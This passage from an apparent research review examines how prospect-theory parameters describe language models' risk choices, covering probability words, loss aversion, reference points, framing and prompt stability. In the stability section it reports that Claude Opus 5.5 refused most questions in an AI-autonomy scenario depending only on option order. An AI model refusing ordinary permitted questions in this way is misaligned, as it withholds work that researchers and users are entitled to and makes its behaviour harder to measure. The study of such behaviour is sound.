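| Mistral-7B | 22% | 0.58 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 3.65 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11% | 0.90 | 1.74 | 1.91 | 2.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32% | 0.87 | 0.66 | 1.21 | 1.82 |

γ changed for every model, and not always in the same direction. With numbers, Mistral's curve treats a 10% chance as 19%. With words, it treats the same chance as 5%. Loss aversion also changed for four of the five, although the values of 0.01 and 4.00 look like the limits of the search.

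The experiment is better evidence that wording matters than of how much it matters. For Qwen2.5-32B, "somewhat likely" replaced "10%", so the model faced a rather different gamble. Only the two smaller Qwen models had close matches between words and percentages throughout, and neither met Wang and colleagues' standards of fit in both conditions. Mistral was the only model that met them.

Verbal descriptions are also a problem for theories of human choice. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, studied 1,000 choices between options described without numbers. One choice was between a sure payoff of 1 and an option that paid at least 2. Nobody who saw those numbers should take the sure payoff, but the text described it as consistent and the other option as one for risk-takers, so a cautious reader could reasonably choose the sure payoff.

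A version of GPT-4o trained on such choices predicted the majority's preference 87% of the time, better than models that built in a behavioural theory of choice. The tested theory was not prospect theory, but prospect theory has the same difficulty because its formulas need payoffs and probabilities that the text does not supply. For gambles with numbers, adding the tested theory still improved predictions.

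### Odds learned from past results

A trading agent may have only a record of past results to go on. People often choose differently when they learn about a gamble by observing its outcomes than when they read the odds, which psychologists call the description-experience gap. Rare outcomes in particular tend to have less influence on choices made from experience, partly because short records often leave them out. An outcome with a 10% chance is missing from 12% of records with 20 results, and an outcome with a 1% chance is missing from 37% of records with 100 results.

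Ge and colleagues tested a version of this by replacing the stated odds with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The human and AI participants read the lists instead of trying the gambles themselves, so the change from stated odds was milder than in most experiments with people. The correlations measure how well the fitted theory predicted the choices.

| Chooser | γ, stated odds | γ, past payoffs | Correlation, stated odds | Correlation, past payoffs |
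|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.17 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

The change in γ for the three reasoning models at the top probably does not reflect a change in attitude, because they mostly chose the option with the higher expected value in both formats. The lists turned the three pairs of gambles into 24 different pairs, which should identify γ better, and the resulting estimates were almost exactly 1.

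The conversational models became much less consistent. Choice sensitivity (θ) for gains fell at least tenfold in all four, and the theory predicted choices considerably less well for three of them. GPT-4.1 went from underweighting small chances to overweighting them, but the fit was poor both times. When shown past payoffs, people chose closer to expected value, but the conversational models moved further from it.

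Smaller models trained in reasoning sometimes still did worse with past payoffs than with stated odds. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the correlation fell from 1.00 with stated odds to 0.54 with past payoffs, and θ for gains fell from 1,000 to 7. A deployer who tested this model only on stated odds would have expected it to calculate almost perfectly.

### A distorted weight or a wrong belief

An agent that learns about a risk from words or past results doesn't know the exact odds, so it has to estimate them. This makes its choices ambiguous in a way they wouldn't be if the odds were stated. Suppose an agent values money in proportion to its amount and will pay up to $11 to remove a risk of losing $100, when the true probability of the loss is 5%. It may believe the probability is 5% but give it a weight of 0.11, as the median person did in the 1992 study, or it may believe the probability is 11% and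 use that figure unchanged.

An agent's belief *b* about a risk affects its choices only through *w*(*b*), where *w* is its weighting curve. Here *w*(*b*) is 0.11 whether the belief is wrong or the weighting is distorted, so varying the amount at stake cannot distinguish the two explanations. But better evidence about the risk would correct only the wrong belief, while distorted weighting would call for different instructions or training.

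Researchers can ask the agent for its estimate, though it may not act on the number it states. They can also find the stated chance of winning at which the agent values a bet as much as a bet on the uncertain event. If the agent applies the same weighting curve to both bets, the curve cancels out and the stated chance equals its belief. Wang and colleagues' method for interpreting probability words works this way. The method will understate the belief of an agent that dislikes vague odds, as GPT-5-Mini's answer for "possible" shows.

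A record of outcomes provides another check. If events an agent rates at 5% happen about 5% of the time, but the agent keeps paying as if they happened 11% of the time, probability weighting becomes the more likely explanation. This check requires many decisions about similar risks, which a deployed agent may well accumulate.

An agent that copied human weighting could waste a lot of money over such a series. With the 1992 median parameters, a person would pay up to $8.26 to remove a 5% chance of losing $100. Based on the probability weight alone, the price would be $11.14, but the curvature of the value function lowers it. The expected loss is $5, so paying $8.26 costs $3.26 more than it saves on average. Over 1,000 such decisions, the agent would spend $8,260 to avoid expected losses of $5,000.

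For a single principal who bears all 1,000 risks, this buys hardly any protection. If the risks are independent, the chance that the uninsured losses would exceed $8,260 is below one in 100,000. Insurance is worth more if the losses tend to occur together, as they do in a market crash. An agent that applies a fixed curve to each decision separately cannot account for that difference.

Underweighting can be just as expensive. An agent with GPT-5-Mini's γ of 2.89 would pay only about two cents to remove the same 5% risk, even with a linear value function. It would turn down insurance priced at $1, which would cost its principal an average of $4,000 over 1,000 decisions.

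### Rare and severe outcomes

Both examples use a 5% chance, which is below the range that the main studies of language models tested. Wang and colleagues and Ge and colleagues both used gambles whose smallest stated probability was 10%. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, and they name very unlikely but extreme outcomes as a case that matters for safety and needs further study.

The fitted parameters cannot replace such a test. The table shows the most an agent with each set of parameters would pay to remove a 0.1% chance of losing $1 million.

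| Parameters | Highest price |
|---|---|
| Expected value | $1,000 |
| People, 1992 medians | $4,400 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, from Ge and colleagues | $2,400 |
| GPT-5.1, from Ge and colleagues | $1,600 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, from Wang and colleagues | $45 |
| GPT-5-Mini, from Wang and colleagues | less than a cent |

Qwen2.5-32B's curve overweights small chances, but its predicted price is still far below the expected loss. With its exponent of 0.60, a loss of $1 million seems only about 60 times as bad as a loss of $1,000, which more than offsets the overweighting. The parameters for GPT-5.1 and Olmo fit Ge and colleagues' gambles equally well but predict prices that differ by half. None of these prices is a reliable forecast, because the weighting formula is least trustworthy for very small chances.

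The closest evidence comes from another task in the study by Li and colleagues. Players repeatedly drew cards from four decks and had to learn from the results which decks paid best. The two best decks had the same average return, but one had frequent small penalties and the other had rarer, larger ones. In the last ten rounds, people chose the two about equally often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the deck with rarer penalties 88% of the time, while o4-mini took the deck with frequent penalties 80% of the time. GPT-4o preferred rarer penalties in the main experiment and in all 19 variations of the prompt.

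These models evidently differ in how they respond to rare losses. However, players lost only points, and the penalties came often enough for them to learn from, unlike a disaster that an agent may never have seen. Researchers can test how a model responds to the risk of such a disaster without waiting for one to happen. They can state a probability of 1% or 0.1%, vary the price of insurance, and record the price at which the model stops buying.

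## Reference points and loss aversion, and where they fail for AI agents

Cumulative prospect theory measures gains and losses from a reference point but does not specify where that point lies. Economists have proposed several rules for locating it in people, but these are hard to apply to an AI agent, which owns nothing and may have only the information in its prompt. Most of the language models tested recently also show little loss aversion when they choose between gambles, though some take very different risks when a story describes their situation as a loss.

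### How people may set their reference points

The simplest candidate for the reference point is the status quo, or what the person has now. This works for laboratory gambles, where participants can count their winnings from zero, but less well for a pay rise. Someone who expected a 5% rise and gets 2% is better off than before but may feel they have lost out.

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, proposed that people measure outcomes against their recent expectations. If someone expected a range of outcomes, the model compares what they get with each one and weights each comparison by the probability of the expected outcome. Expectations in the model have to be realistic, so a person can't expect to do something they would not choose when the time came.

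Goals are another candidate for the reference point. Chip Heath, Richard Larrick and George Wu (1999), in *Goals as Reference Points*, argued that people treat falling short of a goal as a loss. A runner who aimed to finish a marathon in under four hours may be disappointed with 4:01, even if it is a personal best.

*Searching for the Reference Point* (Aurélien Baillon, Han Bleichrodt and Vitalie Spinu, 2020) compared six rules for how people set reference points, using an experiment with payoffs of up to a week's salary. The most common reference points were the status quo and a security level, the most a person can be sure of getting from the options on offer. The results gave little support to expectations as reference points. But participants chose between unfamiliar gambles, so purchase prices and long-held goals had little chance to affect their choices.

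### One portfolio, four reference points

Suppose an agent manages a portfolio that its principal bought for $100,000. The agent can sell the portfolio today for $110,000. If the agent holds it, the portfolio is equally likely to be worth $100,000 or $122,000, so holding has an expected value of $111,000. The principal has said they would like the portfolio to reach $122,000.

| Reference point | Possible source | Sure amount as good as holding | Choice |
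|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | The agent's own holdings | $109,200 | sell |
| $100,000 | The purchase price | $108,200 | sell |
| $110,000 | Today's value, which is also the security level | $108,100 | sell |
| $122,000 | The principal's target | $113,000 | hold |

Every row uses the median parameters from 1992. With a reference point of $110,000, selling has a value of 0. Holding gives an equal chance of gaining $12,000 or losing $10,000. Its value is 0.421 × 12,000^0.88 − 2.25 × 0.454 × 10,000^0.88, or about −1,750, so the agent sells.

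With a reference point of $122,000, selling is a sure loss of $12,000, with a value of −2.25 × 12,000^0.88, or about −8,750. Holding has a 50% chance of losing $22,000 and a 50% chance of losing nothing, with a value of −2.25 × 0.454 × 22,000^0.88, or about −6,770, so the agent holds. If the reference point is below about $114,200, the agent sells.

Either choice can be right, depending on what the principal expected. In a simplified version of Kőszegi and Rabin's model, without curvature or probability weighting, an option is worth its EV plus the average gain minus 2.25 times the average loss. If the principal expected the agent to sell, selling is worth $110,000 and holding is worth $111,000 + $6,000 − $11,250 = $105,750, so the agent should sell. If the principal expected the agent to hold, holding is worth $104,125 and selling only $101,500, so the agent should hold. Kőszegi and Rabin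 suggest that a person would settle on the better of the two plans, which here is selling. But an agent acting for someone else would still need to know what that person expected.

People usually remember what they paid for something and what they hoped to get for it, but a language model starting a new conversation has only the text it is given. That text may not include the principal's total wealth, which is the closest thing to a status quo. An account page may show the purchase price beside today's value, and a standing instruction may include a target. The agent might even use the first number in the prompt as its reference point, whatever that number refers to. Whoever writes the prompt or designs the account page could therefore set the reference point without meaning to. The security level is the easiest of these rules for an agent to follow, because the agent can work it out from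 the options alone.

Researchers who fit the theory to language models usually count gains and losses from zero. This is reasonable when a model chooses between doing nothing and a gamble that could win or lose money, because the status quo and the security level are then both zero. It is less safe when every outcome is a gain. Suppose a model can choose between £5 for certain and a 50% chance of £12. If it counts from the security level of £5, the gamble could gain £7 or lose £5, so loss aversion might lead it to refuse. A researcher who counted from zero would instead attribute the refusal to a curved value function, with an exponent below 0.79.

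### Loss aversion in choices between gambles

Marks and Vollberg estimated loss aversion (λ) by giving models choices between a guaranteed £0 and a gamble with a 50% chance of winning one amount and a 50% chance of losing another. The amounts ranged from £0.20 to £12. Across nine models, λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59.

The models' exponents also varied widely, so λ alone does not measure how cautious a model is. The last column below combines λ with the exponents to give the smallest prize for which each model would risk losing £10.

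| Model | λ | Smallest acceptable prize |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | £4.50 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 1.03 | £11.00 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | £10.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | £11.20 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | £11.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | £10.40 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | £10.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | £10.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | £14.00 |

Seven of the nine models would accept a gamble whose prize is only slightly larger than the possible loss. Under the 1992 human estimates of 2.25 for λ and 0.88 for the exponent, the prize would have to be about £25.

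The two models outside this group are among the hardest to interpret. GPT-4o mini took the gamble in 54% of the trials where the gamble had the lower EV. Llama 4 Maverick took the gamble in 32% of the trials where it had the higher EV and 23% of those where it had the lower, and no version of prospect theory fitted this model's choices well. The λ of 1.59 at the top of the range is therefore poor evidence of loss aversion.

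Even a λ slightly above 1 may reflect how a model breaks ties rather than loss aversion. In a second experiment, Marks and Vollberg asked GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 whether to buy a stock that was equally likely to rise or fall by stated percentages. In three of the six sets of results, the models almost always followed expected value and never bought when the possible gain equalled the possible loss. The fitted λ was 1.106 in all three.

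However, neighbouring amounts in the design differed by at least 11%. With a straight value function, any λ between 1 and about 1.11 would therefore produce the same choices. A simpler rule, maximising EV and declining the gamble when the options tie, would also produce them. Marks and Vollberg do not interpret these estimates, because choices this predictable barely constrain λ.

The way the gambles were presented also mattered for one of these models, Kimi K2.5. Its λ was 1.07 when each gamble came in its own prompt, 1.18 when the model could see its previous answers, and 1.28 when all the gambles came in one list. These estimates also depend on how reliably the model chose between pure losses, so loss aversion may not explain the whole increase. GPT-5 nano's λ never exceeded 1.04.

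Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found a similar result with another family of models. They offered 50:50 gambles with possible gains and losses of $5 to $14, and estimated λ from how much the gain had to increase to offset a larger loss. The Qwen3 models had a λ of about 1 when they reasoned step by step. The estimates for several models that answered without reasoning were not meaningful. Some of these models seemed more likely to accept a gamble as the possible loss grew, which suggests they misunderstood the task.

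### Ratings of how gains and losses would feel

Loss aversion might still appear in models' ratings of gains and losses. Marks and Vollberg asked the same nine models how winning or losing each amount would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). People in a similar experiment had rated gains and losses about equally.

When each amount came in its own prompt, eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, and the ninth, Llama 3.1 (70B), did so only above about £2. Gemini 3 Flash gave wins of £6 to £12 almost the highest possible rating, but rated losses of the same size only about halfway down the negative side. Estimating loss aversion from these ratings would give a λ of about 0.5, whereas Gemini's choices imply 1.04.

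The asymmetry changed when two of the models rated all the amounts in one list. GPT-5 nano rated gains and losses equally, and Kimi K2.5 rated losses somewhat more strongly. The ratings also became almost proportional to the money. Marks and Vollberg suggest that a model can use the other amounts in the list to calibrate each rating. In 25 of its 30 runs, GPT-5 nano simply used the amount itself, rounded to a whole number, as the rating, so winning £12 scored +12 and losing £12 scored −12.

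Models might rate gains so highly because they are trained to be agreeable, but an older Llama model without that training showed the same pattern. Marks and Vollberg treat this evidence as preliminary because the older model answered slightly different prompts. They suggest that models may also have learned the pattern from human writing, which uses positive words more often than negative ones.

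The ratings were also a poor guide to choices. Marks and Vollberg built a model of choice from each run's ratings and compared it with prospect theory. The ratings-based model clearly did better in only one case, when Kimi K2.5 could see its earlier ratings while choosing between gambles. That advantage disappeared when they fitted prospect theory separately to each run. The questions were about the AI's own feelings, so its estimates of a customer's feelings could differ. But a deployer who asks an agent how bad a 10% loss would feel should not treat the answer as a measure of how cautiously the agent will trade.

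### Ownership and loss frames

If people are loss-averse, they should ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, because giving it up counts as a loss. Economists call this the endowment effect. In an experiment published in 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler found that people who had just received a mug asked about twice as much for it as others would pay.

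Tak and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with everyday items such as mugs and notebooks. They either told a model that it had just received the item and asked for the minimum price it would accept, or told it that it did not own the item and asked for the maximum price it would pay. All the tested models gave higher prices for buying than for selling, the opposite of the human pattern. Qwen3-4B's average prices were $5.17 to sell and $7.89 to buy. An agent that traded at those prices would lose $2.72 every time it bought an item and sold it again.

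The researchers suspected that Qwen3 was treating a sale as a way to get rid of something, so they told it that the item was an unexpected gift that somebody else wanted to buy. The average selling price was then $4.13, compared with $3.84 when the prompt said that the owner wanted to get rid of the item. Both were well below the buying price. Tak and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may lead models to quote a fair price instead of pursuing their own interest.

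The wording of the questions could also produce this result without any effect of ownership. If a model estimates that mugs sell for between $5 and $8, it might give the lower figure when asked for a minimum and the higher one when asked for a maximum. People asked similar questions still show the endowment effect. Telling these models that they owned a mug evidently did not affect them the way owning one affects a person.

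*Engineering Simplicity* tested loss frames in sealed-bid auctions, where the best bid is the item's full value. Four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, bid an average of $2.67 below that value under the standard instructions. The average shortfall grew to $3.44 when the prompt gave bidders a starting sum equal to the item's highest possible value and described the outcomes as losses from it. It grew to $3.40 when a different prompt described the payment as a deduction from a starting sum.

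According to the paper, this is the opposite of what a simple account of loss aversion would predict. If failing to win the item feels like a loss, bidders should bid more to avoid it. But loss aversion could explain a change in either direction, depending on the reference point. Bidders who count the payment as a loss and the item as a separate gain should bid less, stopping at the item's value divided by λ if they value money in proportion to its amount. With an average item value of $24.50, the shortfalls would correspond to a λ of about 1.12 under the standard instructions and 1.16 under either loss frame.

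Loss aversion may not be responsible for the change. Neither the loss frame nor the endowment frame had a statistically reliable effect on the size of bidding errors after the researchers corrected for comparing twenty prompts. The models' written plans often included bidding just below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which is sensible when winners pay their own bid but a mistake in this auction. Both frames also tended to increase errors in a school-choice task, where the best strategy was to rank schools honestly. The frames may simply have distracted the models from the rules.

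### When a story describes the loss

The strongest support for prospect theory in this area comes from *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025), which tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on seven scenarios. Each scenario had three options with the same expected value: a certain 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points. The points improved a promising position in the gain version and limited or reversed the damage in a threatening position in the loss version.

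Payne scored the safe option as 0, the middle one as 1 and the riskiest as 2. The table gives the change in score from the gain version to the loss version, averaged across the five models. Prospect theory predicts a positive change, because people tend to take more risks to avoid losses.

| Scenario | Change in risk score | Share choosing the riskiest option in the loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.67 | 86% |
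| Border dispute | +0.43 | 0% |
| Maritime crisis | +0.32 | 1% |
| Border dispute, in French | +0.19 | 6% |
| Business merger | −0.03 | 0% |
| Trade dispute | −0.04 | 0% |
| Career change | −0.51 | 0% |

The paper's abstract emphasises the military scenarios, but the effect in the championship game was about four times as large as in any of them. In the career scenario, all five models became more cautious when they faced a loss. Payne concludes that models have absorbed human biases through language, and that the kind of situation determines which bias appears.

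The positive scores overstate how well the choices fit the theory. If the points count as losses avoided, the 1992 parameters predict the riskiest option in every loss version, whether 2 points or 10 are at stake. Only the choices in the championship game match that prediction. In the maritime and border disputes, the models mostly moved from the safe option to the middle one and almost never chose the riskiest.

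The two versions of a scenario also describe different situations. In the gain version of the championship game, the score is tied with two minutes left, and a guaranteed half-point lead could be enough to win. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, and playing cautiously means certain defeat. GPT-4o chose the riskiest option there as the only realistic chance of a comeback. A coach with no loss aversion who cared only about winning could make the same two choices.

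The other scenarios have similar differences. In the career scenario, the loss version mentions widespread layoffs, which are a good reason to take a guaranteed job. The border dispute is about defending territory in the loss version and expanding it in the gain version, and a government might reasonably accept more risk for defense.

Payne also gave o3 and GPT-4o the same odds in mathematical notation, and the framing effect disappeared. He takes this as evidence that the bias lies in the language of the stories. But the notation included the formula *V*(Δ) = Δ, under which gains and losses count in proportion to their size. A model that follows this formula has no reason to treat the two versions differently, so the test cannot isolate the effect of removing the story. When the prompt required a single choice, both models always took the certain option.

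### How the findings could fit together

Payne's positive result is compatible with a λ close to 1, because λ cancels out when every outcome is a loss. More risk-taking in the loss versions could therefore come from a curved value function, probability weighting or the story, but it is not evidence that losses count for more than gains.

The options in Payne's scenarios also all had the same EV, so even a model that always follows EV had to choose on some other basis. In two runs of a territorial dispute, o3 calculated that the three options had equal EV, then took the middle one in one run and the safe one in the other. In Marks and Vollberg's main experiment, most models followed EV closely when it differed between the options and usually took the sure amount when it did not. A model could behave in both ways if it follows EV when the options differ in EV and chooses based on the story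 when they don't. No model was tested in both studies, so this is a guess.

Researchers could test the strength of the framing effect by keeping Payne's stories and gradually improving the safe option. If a model stops choosing the riskiest option as soon as the safe one is slightly better, the story was only breaking a tie between the options, and the principal loses almost nothing from the framing effect. If the model still takes the risk when the safe option is worth twice as much, the effect is strong enough to matter for a delegated decision.

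A separate test would change only the reference point, as Tversky and Kahneman did with people when they added $70 to the payoffs. In the portfolio example, researchers could hold the sale price and both future values fixed and vary the target in the instructions. An agent that used the target as its reference point and had the 1992 parameters would switch from selling to holding at a target of about $114,200. An agent with no loss aversion and a linear value function would make the same choice at every target.

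The target must have no practical consequences in this test. If the principal needed $122,000 to avoid bankruptcy, holding could be the right choice whatever the agent's attitude to losses. Researchers should also vary an irrelevant number, such as another customer's account balance. If the agent's choice changed with that number too, the agent would be reacting to whatever figures appeared in the prompt, and its response to the target would not show that it had adopted the principal's goal.

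## Whether the parameters survive changes to the prompt

A fitted parameter describes a model's choices under one prompt. If adding "It is a Tuesday" to the prompt makes the model more cautious, its risk attitude is unstable, because the day of the week is no reason to avoid a gamble. Becoming more cautious when told to "avoid unnecessary risk" is steerability, which a principal will usually want. An agent can be stable or steerable without being both, so researchers need to test the two properties separately.

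### The same gamble in other words

Mikaelson and colleagues tested the stability of four recent models on a 50% chance of 20 tokens. They repeated the same prompt, swapped the order of the options, changed the answer format, and showed the sure amounts together or one at a time. They also reworded the prompt, for instance by giving the odds as "5 in 10 times" or by imitating a drill sergeant. The paper reports 37 rewordings, but its appendix describes only 30 besides the original. They also tried adding one of 30 sentences, such as "My financial advisor will review your answer."

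The table shows, in tokens, how much the certainty equivalent (CE) varied, so higher numbers mean less stability. The first row gives a standard deviation, and the others give the gap between the highest and lowest CE.

| Change | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same prompt repeated) | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Rewording | 0.86 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
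| Added sentence | 0.91 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Order of the options | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure amounts together or separate | 1.46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.02 |

Opus 5 is clearly the least stable of the four, although the paper once describes it as more stable than the others, evidently by mistake. Its largest shift is about 15% of the gamble's expected value (EV). Without probability weighting, a drop of that size in the CE, such as from 9.1 tokens to 7.6, would lower the implied α from 0.88 to 0.72.

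The zeros for the other models are less precise than they look, because offers were in whole tokens and any shift between 9 and 10 would not show up. The figures for rewordings and added sentences also leave out the most extreme fifth of the variants. They give a fair picture of typical behaviour, but not of which wording moves the agent furthest, which a deployer also needs to know.

Some of the changes were relevant to the choice. Two of the rewordings told the model that its goal was to maximise its tokens, which is close to an instruction about risk. Some of the added sentences said that the tokens had no use, or that a charity would receive a donation in proportion to them. A sensible chooser might take these facts into account, so the 0.91 for Opus 5 may combine instability with reasonable reactions. Comparing only the sentences with no bearing on the choice, such as one about the widening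 of the Atlantic Ocean, would isolate the instability.

For a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, the order of the options could affect whether it answered at all. Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis because it refused so many questions. In a scenario about how many decisions an AI system may make without human review, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. Parameters fitted only to the questions it answered would miss this effect, and would be based on a set of questions that depended partly on option order.

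### Why the order of the options matters

An order effect is easy to add to the choice rule. Suppose a model values tokens in proportion to their number, and listing an option first raises its score by *b*. The probability of taking a sure amount *s* is then

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ(*s* − CE) + *b*)))

when the sure amount comes first, with −*b* in place of +*b* when it comes second. The model switches to the sure amount at CE − *b*/θ in one order and at CE + *b*/θ in the other, so the measured CEs differ by 2*b*/θ.

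For example, if *b* is 1, the model takes the first of two equally good options 73% of the time. At a choice sensitivity (θ) of 2, swapping the options moves the measured CE by one token, about as much as for Opus 5. At a θ of 20, it moves the CE by only a tenth of a token. A model can therefore strongly prefer the first position and still look stable if it is sensitive enough to the difference in value.

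Buchanan and Foster measured this preference for position directly by offering models two identical portfolios. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means that position makes no difference. Buchanan and Foster argue that this has no economic consequence, since the portfolios are the same. That is true of identical portfolios, but a preference for position can also decide between options that are nearly equal in value, and a certainty equivalent is by definition the point where two options are equal in value.

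Buchanan and Foster removed the order effect from their estimates by presenting each menu in both orders and averaging the results. This is the right way to estimate a risk attitude, but a deployed agent normally sees its options in only one order. A deployer should therefore look at how much the results differ between the two orders, as well as at the average.

They also added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the other two. In prospect theory, each option's value depends only on its own outcomes and probabilities, so a bad third option should not affect the choice between the others. The third portfolio mostly left the models' ranking of the original two unchanged but altered how strongly they preferred one to the other. Again, the change matters most when two options are close in value, as competing index funds often are.

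In the study by Ge and colleagues, the order of the options strongly affected the conversational models but hardly affected the reasoning models. People were closer to the reasoning models in this respect. For the pair of gambles with almost equal expected values, choosing by position would cost a principal very little. In the other two pairs, it would cost the principal one-eighth of the larger expected value whenever it led the model to pick the worse gamble.

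### Gains, losses and requests for an explanation

Ge and colleagues also found that conversational models were much more sensitive than reasoning models to whether the amounts were gains or losses. However, their measure counts a model as consistent if it *reverses* its choice when gains become losses. One pair offers an 80% chance of 5,000 or a certain 3,500:

| Chooser | Choice between gains | Choice between losses | Counts as consistent |
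|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected value | gamble | certain amount | yes |
| Has the 1992 median parameters | certain amount | gamble | yes |
| Always avoids risk | certain amount | certain amount | no |
| Always picks the first option | first option | first option | no |

An agent that follows either expected value or prospect theory can therefore get a perfect score. The conversational models' low scores don't show that they react to losses as people do, and the models' preference for particular positions may partly explain them. Winning 5,000 and losing 5,000 are also different outcomes, so a model that treats them differently isn't necessarily unstable.

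Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most conversational models closer to EV, even though the request does not change which option is better. Asking for a mathematical explanation was often less effective. Both requests reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's agreement with EV.

The reasoning models varied more than the overall contrast suggests. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models barely changed, but Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved like the conversational models. Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think changed considerably when asked for a mathematical explanation. A deployer who adds "explain your reasoning" to make an agent easier to audit should therefore repeat the risk tests with that instruction in the prompt.

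Ge and colleagues also tested eight models with different opening words in the prompt: "You will be provided with", "Here are" or "Please consider". The division between reasoning and conversational models remained. This supports their general conclusion about the two groups, but it does not show that each model's parameters stayed the same.

### Stability can come from a fixed rule

Newer models have become more stable and more risk-neutral, and Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that both trends come from the models calculating expected value. The calculation gives the same answer whatever the wording of the question. If they are right, a model's stability comes from the arithmetic, and the model need not have a settled attitude to risk.

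The tests used realistic scenarios in which models were risk-averse. In three of these, the bad outcome was a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips. Changing the prompt moved the certainty equivalent by 15% to 24% of the distance between the gamble's worst and best outcomes. In some scenarios, most of the instability came from adding a sentence that told the model to maximise the quantity.

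In three matched scenarios, the bad outcome crossed a threshold with a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. The models were just as far from EV here, but the CE changed by only 1% to 6%. So models can be stable without maximising EV. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model is stable when the scenario points to a single rule, such as "take the higher average" or "never risk crossing the threshold". When the scenario leaves the rule open, small changes to the prompt can make the model switch rules.

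The explanation rests on only six scenarios, but if it is right, it limits what a stable parameter can predict. Someone who fitted prospect theory to the bank scenario might find strong and very stable risk aversion. The fitted value function would represent the caution as a response to the size of the outcomes, when it came from the threshold. If the threshold were removed, the same parameters would predict caution that the model no longer showed.

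### How stable people's parameters are

People's parameters are moderately stable over time. In *Cognitive Models of Risky Choice*, Andreas Glöckner and Thorsten Pachur (2012) fitted cumulative prospect theory to each participant's choices in two sessions a week apart. All the parameters correlated across the sessions, especially in a simple version of the theory. Parameters fitted to an individual also predicted that person's choices better than one fixed set of parameters, expected value or several rules of thumb did.

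Renato Frey and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits*, gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults and retested 109 of them after six months. A general tendency to take risks, estimated mainly from people's descriptions of themselves, was highly stable. Choices in behavioural tasks, including gambles, were less stable and only weakly related to the self-descriptions. So even for people, a parameter fitted to gambles is a weaker guide to a lasting trait than readers might expect from the word "preference".

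These results can't be compared directly with the token figures. A correlation across sessions measures whether the more cautious people remain the more cautious ones, even if everyone's answers shift. The token figures measure how far one model's CE moves. If every model had a CE of 9.5 on both occasions, all would be perfectly stable, but the correlation would be undefined because the models didn't differ from one another.

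Retesting a language model also differs from retesting a person, who may be in a different mood a week later and may remember some of the questions. An unchanged model given the same prompt again varies only through random sampling, so rewording the prompt or testing an updated version of the model would be closer to a human retest.

Glöckner and Pachur's test of prediction would be more useful for AI agents than comparing correlations. Researchers could fit parameters to a model's choices under one wording and use them to predict its choices under another. If those parameters predicted no better than expected value or parameters fitted to a different model, they would not have captured anything distinctive about the model that lasted beyond the original prompt.

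### Steering with instructions and personas

Simple instructions can greatly change a model's apparent risk attitude. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six small open models a 13-question test that financial planners use to measure risk tolerance, with higher scores meaning more tolerance. They used cautious, neutral and aggressive prompts, each phrased five ways.

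| Model | Cautious | Neutral | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.9 | 22.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.7 | 25.6 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21.5 | 24.9 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.0 | 27.8 | 33.3 |

The two models trained to follow instructions moved much further than the two trained for reasoning or mathematics. But the test does not measure risk attitude cleanly. One question offers a choice of $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. The last option gets the highest score for risk tolerance, but its expected value is also twice the next highest, so a risk-neutral model would choose it and be scored as risk-tolerant.

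*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* measured how prompts affect the parameters. The researchers told GPT-4o to answer according to a list of adjectives describing one personality trait, at strengths from 1 to 9. A prompt for low conscientiousness, for example, included "very messy" and "very careless". The table shows how the strength of each trait correlated with the fitted parameters.

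| Parameter | Openness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α (gains) | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.04 | −0.25 | 0.01 |
| β (losses) | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.24 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
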